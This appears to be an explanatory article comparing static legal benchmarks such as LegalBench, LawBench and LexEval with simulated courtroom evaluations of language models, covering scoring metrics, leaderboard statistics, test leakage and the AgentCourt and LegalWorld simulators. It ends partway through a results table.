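# Testing Legal Language Models in Courtroom Dialogue and in Fixed Legal Questions

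## How legal AI is tested and what happens in a hearing

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do many kinds of legal work. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents in Law*, sort that work into five areas: legal research, litigation and dispute resolution, compliance, advice and transactions, and office administration. Litigation includes predicting judgments, drafting court papers and running courtroom simulations, which are staged hearings where language models play some or all of the participants. Law schools have long used mock trials to train students, and a simulated trial needs no courtroom or volunteers. Simulations can also test the models, as an alternative to the older method of asking them legal questions and marking the answers.

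### Benchmarks, models and graders

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a common scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Most legal benchmarks, including LegalBench and LawBench, are static tests, in which the model receives a complete question in one message and returns one reply for scoring. In an interactive test, the model's replies affect what information it receives next. For example, if the model doesn't ask a client about a deadline, the client may never mention it.

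In most of this research, the language model being tested (the evaluated model) talks to another language model (the environment model), which plays the other participants, such as clients, witnesses or opposing lawyers. In *Ready Jurist One*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models this way on 508 consultations, drafting tasks and hearings built from Chinese judgments and legal articles.

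Some of the models tested are general. Others are legal-specific, meaning their developers further trained an existing model on legal texts or tasks. Further training on a narrower set of examples is called fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues included two legal-specific models, LawLLM and Chatlaw2.

Scoring is easy when the right reply is a yes, a number or an article of a statute, because a program can compare it with the stored answer. A lawyer (expert review) or another language model (a model grader) has to read and mark a judgment or a piece of advice. The model grader usually receives a reference answer or a checklist along with the text. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that a program can often score a criminal sentence by comparing the prison term or fine with the real one. They chose a model grader for civil cases because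 two civil judgments can differ in the claims, the parties held liable, the form of liability, the sums and the number of separate orders, and matching words or fields would miss much of that.

A test of legal AI can score the final product, such as the judgment (an outcome score), or the steps taken to reach it (a process score). Both matter, because a trial is defective if the court does not hear one of the parties, even when the result is correct.

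### A Chinese civil hearing

Jia and colleagues divide a civil hearing into preparation, investigation, debate, mediation and decision. (In English, they sometimes write "court mitigation" when they mean mediation.) This order is close to the one in the *Civil Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2023)*.

During preparation, the clerk checks who is present and announces the rules of the courtroom. The presiding judge then confirms the parties' identities, announces the subject of the case and the judges' names, explains the parties' rights, and asks whether anyone is applying to have a judge step aside (recusal).

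The investigation stage takes place in the courtroom and begins with the parties stating their positions. Witnesses then testify, or the court has the testimony of absent witnesses read out. The court next turns to documents, objects, recordings and electronic data, and then to expert opinions and any inspection records. In the simulation by Jia and colleagues, each side also comments on the other's evidence at this stage and the judge questions both, but the parties may not yet argue with each other.

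The parties argue their cases during the debate. The plaintiff speaks first, the defendant replies, any third party has a turn, and then they respond to one another. The judge closes the debate by asking each for a final opinion, in the same order. If a settlement looks possible, the court may attempt mediation before judgment, and if mediation fails, it must decide promptly. The written judgment must state the claim, the facts found, the law applied with reasons, the outcome and how to appeal.

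Not every real case goes through all of this. Under Article 163, simple cases, which a single judge hears, need not follow the fixed order of investigation and debate. The simulations vary too. Chen and colleagues include a stage for final statements but none for mediation. Jia and colleagues include a mediation stage, but they instruct the environment model, which plays the two sides' lawyers, to refuse mediation every time.

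### A Chinese criminal trial

The table takes its speakers from China's Criminal Procedure Law as last amended in 2018, which China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* provides in English. That text was still current on 2 November 2026, when the national legislature began the first reading of a 55-article draft amendment, according to Xinhua's *China mulls amendments to Criminal Procedure Law to better protect rights* (2026). The table's stages come from SimCourt, a simulator for criminal cases that Zhang, Li and colleagues present in *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025).

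| Stage | Who speaks |
|---|---|
| Preparation | The presiding judge checks attendance, introduces the panel, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, and explains the rights to seek recusal and to a defence. If the defendant is pleading guilty, the judge checks that the plea is voluntary. |
| Investigation | The prosecutor reads the indictment. The defendant and the victim may respond to it. The prosecutor may question the defendant, as may the judges, and the defence lawyer may do so with the presiding judge's permission. |
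| Evidence | Prosecutor and defence show their exhibits, and the court hears written testimony from absent witnesses. Both sides may question witnesses who attend, again with permission. |
| Debate | Prosecutor, defendant and defence lawyer argue about the evidence, guilt and sentence. |
| Final statement and judgment | The defendant speaks last. The panel withdraws to deliberate and then gives judgment. |

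The panel can find the defendant guilty, innocent, or not guilty because the evidence is insufficient. When a defendant has pleaded guilty and accepted punishment, the court generally adopts the charge and sentence the prosecution recommends, with listed exceptions such as an involuntary plea. The judge therefore has less to decide in a simulated trial of this kind than in a contested one.

SimCourt has five roles: a judge, a prosecutor, a defence attorney, a defendant and a stenographer, who also announces the rules of the court. Jia and colleagues use a shorter criminal trial whose only stages are preparation, investigation and decision. It has no separate debate or final statement by the defendant, although Chinese law keeps the final statement even in summary proceedings, which drop most other formalities.

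### An appeal argument in the United States

Oral argument in an American appeal has few of these parts. According to *The Court and Its Procedures*, a US Supreme Court leaflet, most hearings there have no jury or witnesses because the Court is usually reviewing another court's decision. The Justices work from the record of the earlier proceedings and from each side's written arguments, called briefs. Each side normally has half an hour for oral argument.

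The Supreme Court of the United States' *Visitor's Guide to Oral Argument* explains that a lawyer for each side makes a presentation and answers questions from Justices who are already familiar with the facts and the legal positions. Speeches are therefore of little use, and the encyclopedia entry *Oral Argument* describes Justices who interrupt the lawyers and even debate one another through rhetorical questions to them. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's summary of the rules, any Justice may interrupt once a lawyer has had two minutes, and at the end of each side's argument every Justice may ask questions in turn, in order of seniority.

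Opinions differ on how well this works. Sullivan and Canty (2015), in *Interruptions in Search of a Purpose*, cite both an admiring remark about the Justices' "rapid-fire" questioning and a complaint that they joke, clown and interrupt each other.

A language model playing a lawyer in a hearing has to answer awkward questions at once and then return to its argument. A model playing the judge has to look for the weak point in what it has just heard, and it would do that badly if it were prone to sycophancy, the tendency to accept a speaker's framing when it should test it.

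### One dispute in four formats

In an invented case under Chinese law, a bakery orders an oven for 200,000 yuan and pays 120,000 in advance. The oven arrives three weeks late and cannot hold its temperature. The bakery withholds the remaining 80,000 and sues for the return of its advance, and the seller counterclaims for the 80,000.

In the simplest test, the model must give the number of the article of the Civil Procedure Law that lets the court try the counterclaim together with the bakery's claim. The correct answer is 143. A program compares the model's answer with the stored one at almost no cost, and anyone who repeats the comparison gets the same mark. A correct answer is evidence that the model knows the rule, but not that it would recognise a counterclaim during a hearing, when the seller's lawyer says only that the bakery still owes money.

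A four-option question can come closer to the courtroom. For example, the question can describe a case under ordinary procedure in which both sides have presented and challenged their evidence and the judge has finished asking questions. The model must then choose what the judge should do next: ask about recusal, call on the bakery to open the debate, take the parties' final opinions, or pronounce judgment. The correct choice is to open the debate. Marking is again automatic, though blind guessing scores a quarter of the marks on average. The question must specify ordinary procedure because Article 163 lifts the fixed order in simple cases, where the stored answer would no longer be the only defensible one. Although the question is about procedure, the test is still static, because someone else has conducted the hearing up to this point and nothing happens after the model's choice.

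In a client interview, the evaluated model starts with much less information. The environment model plays the bakery's owner, who says that the oven is useless and that she wants her money back. She does not mention that she signed a note accepting delivery, that she sent the seller a video of the fault four days later, or that the contract sets a daily penalty for lateness, but she reveals these facts when asked. The evaluated model has to work out what is missing, ask for it, and then produce advice or a document.

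Jia and colleagues run a version of this in which the model may ask one question per turn, for at most 20 rounds, and must finish by drafting a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. They compare names and addresses exactly and leave the claims, facts and evidence to a model grader. They also score the format, by a simple product:

format score = order × labels

The order score is 1 if the sections follow the template's sequence and 0 otherwise, and the labels score is the accuracy of the section headings. A complaint with every heading correct but the evidence placed before the facts scores zero overall. Graders can also mark the questioning, using a rubric (a written list of points to meet) with entries for the delivery note, the video and the penalty clause. Without the rubric, a model that guessed well could get the same mark as one that asked questions.

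The open hearing adds an opponent. Suppose the evaluated model is the bakery's lawyer and receives the bakery's file. It must state the claim, produce evidence when the judge calls for it, object to the seller's evidence, and respond when the seller's lawyer brings up the delivery note. In *AgentCourt* (2024), for example, simulated lawyers argue through several rounds of debate. A grader can score the individual steps or the result, but the result is an uncertain measure of the lawyer's skill because it also depends on the strength of the case and on how well the environment model plays the judge and the opponent.

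Jia and colleagues instead make the evaluated model the judge and have the environment model speak for both parties. The evaluated model receives the parties' details, neutral findings of fact and a list of the five stages. It may address only one party in each turn, has at most 50 rounds, and must end with a reasoned judgment that cites the law. For the process score, a model grader answers 14 yes-or-no questions, and a stage is complete only if every required action in it took place. If the evaluated model does not tell the bakery and the seller what happens when a party fails to appear, the preparation stage counts as incomplete, even if the model did everything else in that stage. A model that covers all five stages in a single speech fails outright.

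The outcome score requires a judgment to compare with. Real cases come with one, but a lawyer would have to write one for the bakery example. Chen and colleagues' grader gives 35 per cent of the mark to agreement with the real judgment's conclusion, 25 per cent to the sums, 20 per cent to who is liable and for what share, and 10 per cent each to the legal basis and to the handling of several parties or orders. These weights are a choice, and a heavier weight on legal basis would lower the score of a model that reached the right figure by citing the wrong article.

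Researchers who favor static tests value questions with known answers, which anyone can put to any model and mark in the same way. Those who favor simulated trials argue that a model may know every rule in the bakery's dispute and still be unable to conduct the hearing. Those who favor review by lawyers hold that only someone who does legal work can tell whether a piece of advice or a draft is fit to use.

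## The case for fixed legal questions

In a static test, only the model being tested changes, so another laboratory can repeat the test a year later and compare results. A simulated hearing is less controlled, because the environment model may argue differently each time and every question depends on what came before.

That control helps researchers find out why a model fails. *LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes two tasks that ask for the prison term in a criminal case. Both supply the facts, the charge and the number of the article that applies, but only one includes the article's text. GPT-4, the best model tested, scored 82.62 out of 100 without the text and 81.91 with it, and most of the other models gained nothing from it either, so missing statute text was evidently not what limited their scores. In a full trial, a wrong prison term could come from a fact the model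 missed during questioning, a plea it misunderstood or a misreading of the article, and researchers would have to work out which.

Static tests are also cheap. On Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a leaderboard that the evaluation company updates as new models appear, Claude Fable 5 takes nine seconds and about 1,520 tokens (word fragments) per question, which costs less than eight cents at the model's list price. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* gives models longer legal jobs with documents and spreadsheets, and each task takes Gemini 4 Argon 29 minutes and costs $10.55. Because each fixed question costs so little, a researcher can put thousands of them, from many areas of law, to every new model.

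### Who wrote the questions

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) began *LegalBench* with a public call in August 2022, asking legal professionals for tasks that were either useful in practice or interesting as legal reasoning. They vetted the submissions for legal correctness. The contributors, who included academics and practising lawyers, became the paper's authors. The benchmark has 162 tasks from 36 sources. Some tasks rework older datasets. For example, a collection of annotated contracts became 38 yes-or-no tasks, one for each type of clause. Others use data that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research and never released, and the contributors wrote the rest for the benchmark.

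LegalBench separates six skills. The first four follow a scheme that American law students learn as IRAC, for issue, rule, application and conclusion:

- *Issue-spotting.* Does a post on a legal advice forum, from someone whose benefits office wants a year of bank records, raise a question of welfare law?
- *Rule-recall.* What are the four requirements for certifying a class action in federal court?
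- *Rule-conclusion.* Alice sells Bob her bicycle. Does the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law govern the contract? (The prompt supplies the rule.)
- *Rule-application.* The questions are the same as for rule-conclusion, but the model must explain its answer. An explanation that says only that the Code governs the sale is correct but gets no credit for analysis, because it never says that a bicycle counts as goods.
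- *Interpretation.* Does this clause let one party inspect the other's books?
- *Rhetorical understanding.* Does this sentence from a judgment define a term?

In one of the rhetorical tasks, the model has to identify the purpose a question served in a US Supreme Court oral argument. A static test can therefore use courtroom dialogue, although the model only reads the exchange and doesn't have to answer the Justice.

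Each task measures one skill, which helps diagnose a model's weaknesses. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from a law exam, where a student spots the issue, states the rule and applies it to the same facts. They also included only questions with objectively correct answers, leaving out those on which "reasonable minds may differ", and the tasks focus heavily on American law and contracts.

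LawBench takes most of the material for its 20 tasks from existing sources, including Chinese legal AI competitions, the national legal exam and a public consultation website. It sorts the tasks into three levels adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 scheme for classifying educational goals. Two tasks test memory, ten test understanding of legal texts and eight test the application of law.

Li, Ai and colleagues (2024) also paid for new questions for *LexEval*, a later Chinese benchmark with 23 tasks and 14,150 questions. They hired 18 people who had passed the national exam. Each wrote 100 trial questions and could continue only if reviewers approved 90 per cent of them. The team paid 70 cents per approved question, or $4,375 for 6,250 questions. The benchmark has six levels: memorization, understanding, logic inference, discrimination (judging legal material, such as whether two cases are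 similar), generation and ethics.

A developer can learn much more from a model's LexEval scores on each type of question than from its average. GPT-4 averaged 52.4, but it got 94 per cent on reading comprehension and 14 per cent on questions about how Chinese law had changed over time. Developers still use the benchmark. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a report on a model for political and legal work, includes it among its tests.

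### How a program marks the reply

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions where the model's reply matches the stored answer. If a LawBench question has one correct option and the reply lists two, the program marks the reply wrong.

Some questions can have several correct labels, and for these LawBench uses F1. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, recall is the share of the correct labels that the model found, and F1 combines them:

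F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

LawBench tests dispute-focus identification by giving a model both sides' positions and having it pick the point in dispute from 16 categories. In one example, a father says his son tricked him into signing a contract to sell his home, and the son replies that his father signed willingly and received the sale price. The stored answer is "contract effectiveness", meaning whether the contract is valid. A model that answered both "contract effectiveness" and "property division" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4 scored 41.65 out of 100 on this task. The scoring program searches the reply for category names, so a model that wrote "this is not about property division" could lose marks for mentioning it.

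This skill matters in a hearing because a judge has to identify the dispute before asking useful questions about it. Here, though, the test presents both parties' positions complete and in order.

Article recitation tests memory. The model must recite a given article, such as Article 257 of the Criminal Law, and a program compares its reply with the official text using Rouge-L. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the reply, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the official text. The usual version of Rouge-L combines the two as F1.

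An invented article of 12 words reads, "The court shall not accept evidence that a party obtained by threats." A model that recites it without the "not" reverses the rule but still scores 0.96 out of 1 on Rouge-L. All 11 words of its reply appear in the original in the same order, so precision is 11 ÷ 11 = 1 and recall is 11 ÷ 12 = 0.92. Another model writes, "Evidence obtained by a party through threats is inadmissible." This is correct but scores only 2 × 4 ÷ (9 + 12) = 0.38, because the longest sequence it shares with the article has four words ("evidence", "obtained", "by", "threats").

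Rouge-L is tolerable for recitation, since the task is to reproduce the wording. GPT-4 scored only 15.38 on it, and the best score, 43.05, went to a legal-specific model, Wisdom-Interrogatory. Rouge-L suits the consultation task much less well. In that task the model answers a real user's question, such as how long the police may take to issue a report on a fatal road accident, and gives the legal basis. The stored answers average 395 characters. If the program counts characters, a correct reply of 40 characters cannot score above 2 × 40 ÷ (40 + 395) = 0.18 against an answer of that length. GPT-4 scored 19.65 on consultation, slightly below the 20.29 of Baichuan-13B-Chat, a much weaker model. On multiple-choice case analysis, GPT-4 scored 48.6 and Baichuan-13B-Chat 27.0. The consultation score is therefore very unlikely to measure the quality of the advice.

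Both Chinese teams concede that Rouge-L does not capture legal quality, and Fei and colleagues suggest trying language models as graders instead. But only four tasks in each Chinese benchmark use Rouge-L, and only seven of LegalBench's 162 tasks ask for open-ended text. The remaining tasks are closed questions, for which the argument for static tests is strongest.

Even a short question can have a debatable answer. Vals AI gives the example of a LegalBench question about where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model chose Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, mentioned Rule 4 only in passing, and got no credit. Vals AI calls the question tricky, since both rules deal with notice and the question doesn't specify which kind.

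### The leaderboard in October 2026

The top three models and their scores were the same on 13 October 2026 as on 1 October. The table also includes some of the other 148 models for comparison.

| Rank | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 88.56% |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.99% |
| 18 | GPT 5 | 86.02% |
| 50 | Hy4 Preview | 83.76% |
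| 66 | GPT 5.2 | 82.76% |
| 74 | GPT 4o (November 2024) | 82.21% |
| 138 | GPT 3.5 | 64.37% |

Whether 0.26 points between first and third means anything depends first on the number of questions. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, counts 89,485 in LegalBench. If a model answers all of them and gets about 88.5 per cent right, the standard error of its score is

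√(0.885 × 0.115 ÷ 89,485) ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two leading models' scores is about 0.15 points, so a gap has to reach about 0.30 points to be significant at the usual 95 per cent level. The gaps among the leading three are smaller than that. If the models answered only 5,000 questions, the gap would have to be about 1.25 points. Comparing two models question by question could detect smaller differences, since they probably get many of the same questions wrong, but a difference of 0.05 points between Claude Fable 5 and its successor is no reason to prefer either.

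Two-thirds of the questions (59,611) test interpretation, and only 2,227 require a legal conclusion. If every question counts equally, a model that is ten points worse than its rival at reaching conclusions would lose only a quarter of a point overall, about the gap between first and third place. The scores for each skill are therefore more useful than the overall score for choosing a model for a particular job.

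Larger gaps are still informative. GPT 5.2 scores more than three points below the earlier GPT 5, a decline a developer would want to investigate. The leaderboard also helps with buying decisions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores less than two points below the leader and costs about a thirteenth as much per token.

### Crowding at the top

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) treats a benchmark as surpassed once a model reaches 80 per cent accuracy. By October 2026, 93 of the 151 models on the LegalBench leaderboard had done so. The best score, about 89 per cent, was only about six points above that of GPT 4o from November 2024. Part of the remaining 11 per cent may consist of questions like the one about notice, on which a better lawyer would not necessarily score higher.

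Researchers call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses an index from Akhtar and colleagues:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between leading models divided by its standard error.

The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. It normally uses the top five models, but the first and third are enough to show how it behaves. With the simple standard errors above, R is about 1.7 if the models answered all 89,485 questions, and the index is 0.05, which counts as low saturation. With 5,000 questions, R is about 0.4 and the index is 0.85, which counts as high. A large test can therefore still separate models statistically when the differences between them are too small to matter to a lawyer.

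Harder tasks leave models more room to improve, but they are expensive, and tests made of them tend to be small. On HLAB-Vals-1.1, Gemini 4 Argon led on 19 November 2026 with 27.08 per cent, and the next two models both scored 25.00 per cent. Those scores match 13 and 12 passes out of 48 tasks. If the test does have 48 tasks, first and second place are one task apart. HLAB-Vals-1.1 also moves away from the static format, since the model works through files with tools.

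Open-ended questions do not necessarily separate the top models either. *LexRubric* (2026), which grades Chinese exam and consultation answers against rubrics, found that its top three models were statistically indistinguishable, even though all three had clear room for improvement.

### Leaked questions

A high score may reflect memorized answers if the test questions were in the model's training data. On LawBench, the legal model Fuzi-Mingcha scored 97.59 on reading comprehension, compared with 56.50 for GPT-4 and less than 65 for every other model. But it got only 7.8 per cent on four-option questions about basic legal knowledge. Fei and colleagues suspect that its training data included the reading test, which came from a public competition in 2019.

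Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, looked for leakage in SARA, a set of American tax problems that supplies two of LegalBench's tasks. They showed models an original SARA problem among three rewordings, with "none of the above" as a fifth option, and asked which was the original. Because models favour certain positions in a list, the researchers first gave them quizzes containing only rewordings, then placed the original where each model seldom looked. They corrected for chance as follows:

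contamination = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Suppose a model normally picks the second option 10 per cent of the time but picks it 60 per cent of the time when the original text is there. The result is (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.56, a strong sign that the model has seen the text before.

They then made new problems by changing rates in the statute or shifting the amounts in cases by up to 30 per cent. SARA's tax rules and cases are also written as computer programs, which could calculate the new correct answers. They concluded that leakage had partly inflated the models' scores, and that the scores were unstable when rules and cases changed. Scores were more stable for systems that used a language model only to translate the case into logic and left the reasoning to a program. A lower score on altered problems does not prove memorisation, since a model may simply do worse with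 unfamiliar numbers, but either explanation is a reason to doubt the original score.

Leakage is worse in some benchmarks than in others. *RefineBench* (2025), which takes some of its problems from the California bar exam, found signs of it in only 0.1 per cent of its questions and 0.5 per cent of its reference answers. The check used a single older model, LLaMA2-13B, so it is weak evidence about newer models with far more training data.

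Defenders of static tests can point to ways of keeping the questions out of a model's training data. Li and colleagues avoided datasets that developers had already used heavily and commissioned new questions, but they then published the benchmark, so later models could train on it. Professional exams supply new questions with an official key at every sitting. A model whose training ended before the exam cannot have seen them, but this protection lasts only until the next generation of models.

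Test owners can also keep the questions private. In 2025 Vals AI found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite matched the larger Flash on several public benchmarks but trailed it by about 10 per cent on private ones, including a test on case law. On LegalBench, the September 2025 versions of the two models are only 0.59 points apart in thinking mode. Leakage could explain the contrast, but so could harder private questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted tests can reach training data indirectly, for instance when one model learns from another's output. Secrecy also weakens the case for fixed questions, because outsiders cannot check a private answer key or repeat the test.

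### Do static scores predict performance in dialogue?

Nobody appears to have published a correlation between static and interactive scores in law. A researcher could measure one fairly easily by giving LawBench or LexEval to the 17 models that Jia and colleagues put through consultations and hearings, then comparing the two rankings. Across a wide range of models the correlation would probably be positive, because a model that cannot follow a legal text will struggle in both settings. Among the top models it could be close to zero, even if legal knowledge matters a great deal in court, because their static scores hardly differ.

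Some indirect evidence comes from LexRubric, which found that most strong models scored higher on exam questions than on legal consultation, where users' accounts were longer and more varied. This shows that consultation is harder, but it does not show that exams are a poor guide to it. If every model scored ten points lower on consultation, the ranking would stay the same. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), which tests models on Indian legal exams, accepts that public exams are only proxies for live courtroom practice.

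Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that how well benchmarks predict a model's performance depends on who prepares its input. Benchmark questions usually arrive with the facts ordered and irrelevant details removed, work a lawyer would otherwise have to do. Lou and Shin think current benchmarks may be a reasonable guide to how a model will perform for a lawyer, but say the relationship is "not established" for people without one. In a small experiment, they rewrote multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark of law school exams, to imitate two kinds of flaw found in submissions from people without lawyers. All three models they tested did worse.

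Lou and Shin's description of the benchmarks is a little too sweeping. LegalBench takes 16 of its issue-spotting tasks from posts on a public advice forum, and LawBench's consultation questions come from ordinary users. But these questions still don't let the model ask for a missing fact. Lou and Shin also raise a more serious problem, citing work by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) in which training for better reasoning made models 24 per cent worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. A model could therefore improve on complete questions while becoming less likely to detect that the bakery's owner has left something out.

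## The case for simulated trials

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) objects, as Lou and Shin do, that benchmarks such as LegalBench, LawBench and LEXam supply the relevant facts ready-made. In its own test, the model talks with a simulated client for up to ten turns, then writes a memo analysing the case. The client's account is incomplete and often wrong about the law.

A static test also has no opponent. If the seller's lawyer produced the bakery's signed delivery note, a model that ignored it and repeated its opening argument would do badly in court. A test that marks only the opening argument would not reveal this weakness.

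Jia and colleagues add that static tests score the accuracy of the result and neglect procedural justice. If a question doesn't ask the model to run a hearing, it can't test whether the model would hear the seller. A test that stops after one reply also can't detect whether a model would concede a point in its third turn and deny it in its tenth.

These points about what static tests measure are hard to dispute, but a test can still predict a skill it doesn't measure.

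### Do static scores mislead?

Some proponents of simulation make the stronger claim that scores on fixed questions misrepresent how models will perform in practice. Jia and colleagues say that legal-specific models do about as well as OpenAI's GPT models on LawBench, yet fall behind even general models smaller than themselves in simulated consultations and hearings. They conclude that these legal-specific models have the knowledge but lack the ability to interact.

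That argument works only if the static scores were level, and other results cast doubt on this. An appendix to *AgentCourt* gives LawBench scores for three legal-specific models, HanFei-7B, Lawyer-LLaMA-13B and ChatLaw-33B. They roughly matched a general model on consultation, where the scoring method barely measures the quality of advice. On identifying the point in dispute, they scored between 6.4 and 8.3, against 18.4 for the general model. These are not the models that Jia and colleagues tested, but their low scores on the dispute task, the closest in LawBench to a hearing, suggested that they would struggle in one.

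Better evidence would be a pair of models where one is clearly ahead on static questions and the other is clearly ahead in hearings on the same area of law. Without such cases, the argument for simulated trials rests mainly on what static tests leave out.

### How AgentCourt stages a hearing

*AgentCourt* simulates Chinese civil cases with six roles: a plaintiff, a defendant, a lawyer for each, a judge and a court clerk. The paper first appeared in August 2024 and was published in the Findings of ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. In the 2024 version, Baidu's ERNIE-Speed-128K model plays the parties and their lawyers.

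The cases come from 10,000 civil judgments on China's public judgments website. The researchers kept the 1,389 that recorded both the plaintiff's claims and the defendant's defence. To avoid near-duplicates, they grouped similar cases and chose 1,000 representative ones. They measured similarity with BERT, a language model that turned each case's introduction into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

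The pleadings that set out each side's case are usually confidential in China, so the researchers had ERNIE-Speed-128K write simulated ones from the judgments and remove identifying details. This produced 1,000 training cases and 50 test cases. A judgment contains the facts that a court thought worth recording, so pleadings based on it are probably tidier than those a real lawyer would receive.

Each simulation begins with two residents who fall into a dispute and go to a law firm, which assigns them lawyers at random. They tell their lawyers everything relevant and then stay away from the hearing, as real parties often do. The hearing has a fixed order:

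1. The clerk opens the trial.
2. The plaintiff's lawyer reads the complaint, and the defendant's lawyer reads the defence.
3. The judge summarises the points in dispute.
4. The plaintiff's lawyer presents evidence and the defendant's lawyer responds to it. They then swap roles for the defendant's evidence.
5. The lawyers debate for a number of rounds that the researchers set in advance.
6. The judge gives a verdict, and the clerk records the trial.

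AgentCourt therefore supplies some, but not all, of what static tests lack. The lawyers face an opponent and must keep up an argument over several turns. However, they never have to discover a missing fact, because their clients have told them everything. They also can't get the procedure wrong, because the program controls who speaks next. In the published outline of the program, the evidence, debate and verdict take place only if nobody objects to the judge's summary, and there are no instructions for handling an objection.

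Zhang and colleagues, who later built the criminal simulator SimCourt, describe AgentCourt as a simplified simulation of trial debate. In their own evaluation, they score the conduct of the trial against guidelines that Chinese judges widely use. Jia and colleagues test procedure more directly by making the evaluated model the judge.

### How AgentCourt's lawyers learn

AgentCourt's main purpose is to improve the lawyers through practice, by a method its developers call adversarial evolution. The language model itself never changes. Instead, each lawyer keeps three collections of notes, one on legal provisions, one on debate experience and one on past cases, and adds to them after every hearing. The rule for updating them amounts to:

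notes after case *n* = notes after case *n* − 1, plus the lawyer's reflections on case *n*

Before each reply, the lawyer writes a search query based on the dialogue so far and retrieves the notes closest to it in meaning. It then discards any that don't seem useful and adds the rest to its prompt:

reply = model(dialogue so far, useful notes)

In one example, a plaintiff says that two companies acting as its freight agents ignored its instructions and had the carrier release the cargo. It wants compensation for the lost cargo and 5,000 yuan for travel expenses. In one run, the plaintiff's lawyer has notes from 1,000 earlier cases and the defendants' lawyer has none.

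The plaintiff's lawyer might search its notes for freight agency and unauthorised release. In court, it argues that a contract existed, that releasing the cargo broke the plaintiff's instructions, and that the defendants should pay the travel expenses and court fees. The defendants' lawyer replies that the plaintiff has not itemised the travel expenses. The judge awards compensation for the cargo but refuses the travel expenses.

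If this were a training case, both lawyers would then write up what they had learned. They are instructed to record the type of dispute, a few keywords and some possible lines of response in the case collection, and general lessons and what the opponent did well in the experience collection. Their notes on legal provisions cover how to use each one and how effective it was. The plaintiff's lawyer might note that it should itemise travel expenses and attach receipts, and it could retrieve that advice the next time a client claimed them. The adversarial part of the method is meant to turn an opponent's successful objection into a lesson for later cases.

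The researchers also ran the shipment case with the notes given to the defendant's lawyer instead, and the judge rejected all the plaintiff's claims. AgentCourt presents the two runs as evidence that the notes help, since the lawyer who had them won both times. But the judge reached opposite conclusions about the same cargo, so at least one verdict must be wrong. A lawyer that learns from such verdicts may be learning what persuades the model acting as judge rather than what the law requires.

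The second run also contains a legal mistake. The defendants' lawyer, who had the notes, cited Article 200 of the Civil Procedure Law for the rule that a plaintiff must prove its claims, and the judge repeated the citation. In the current law that rule is in Article 67, which the lawyer without notes had cited. AgentCourt connects the notes on legal provisions to an outside legal database to keep them accurate, but its training procedure doesn't check the simulated verdicts against the real ones, so a bad argument that wins can be recorded in the notes as a good one.

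After 1,000 cases, the lawyers did slightly better on LawBench. The table shows the starting model and the better of the two trained lawyers.

| LawBench task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting articles of law | 16.84 | 20.20 |
| Identifying the point in dispute | 18.40 | 21.60 |
| Identifying the topic of a legal question | 31.20 | 33.80 |
| Consultation | 16.74 | 18.34 |

The improvement in recitation is unsurprising, since the trained lawyers can consult a collection of legal provisions. It is also unclear which model produced these scores. According to the 2024 text, the lawyers used ERNIE-Speed-128K, but the later appendix gives identical figures for GPT-4o-mini, so one of the labels is presumably wrong.

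The final paper reports a 12.1 per cent improvement on CourtBench, its own set of four-option questions about moments in a hearing. Practising lawyers who compared debates also preferred the trained simulated lawyers. CourtBench is a static test, so even researchers who favour simulation rely partly on fixed questions to measure progress.

### When a drafting error reaches the trial

Suppose the bakery's lawyer forgets to include the contract's daily penalty for lateness in the complaint. The omission would lose a few marks on a drafting test, but in a real case it could affect the evidence, the debate and the judgment. Most simulations don't capture this effect because they start each stage from the correct facts of the case.

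*LegalWorld* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates a Chinese civil dispute in which the consequences of earlier stages carry into later ones. The five stages are consultation, drafting the complaint or defence, the first trial, drafting the appeal or the response to it, and the second trial. The evaluated model plays one party's lawyer throughout, while environment models play both clients, the opposing lawyer and the judges.

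The simulator draws on 75,309 real disputes for which the researchers found both the original judgment and the appeal judgment. They matched the two by case number, parties and type of claim, and left out appeals that ended without a substantive hearing. A language model then extracted the claims, evidence, findings and other details from each pair. The simulator shows each participant only what they should know at that stage, so a lawyer doesn't see the other side's evidence until the court examines it.

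Clients and lawyers also each keep a running record of the case, which they can correct or add to at the end of each stage. A lawyer's record covers the facts, the status of each piece of evidence, the points in dispute and the positions taken so far. If the lawyer misunderstands the client during the consultation, the mistake can therefore reappear months later in the simulated case.

Simulating a complete case this realistically takes about 500,000 tokens on average, so Zuo and colleagues ran their main experiments on 100 cases, five from each of the 20 most common types of dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the model grader, and Qwen3.5-Plus played the environment roles. The table gives some of the scores, out of 1, for consultation and for the stages up to the end of the first trial.

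| Evaluated model | Spotting issues | Identifying parties | Stating claims | Using evidence in court | Legal reasoning in court |
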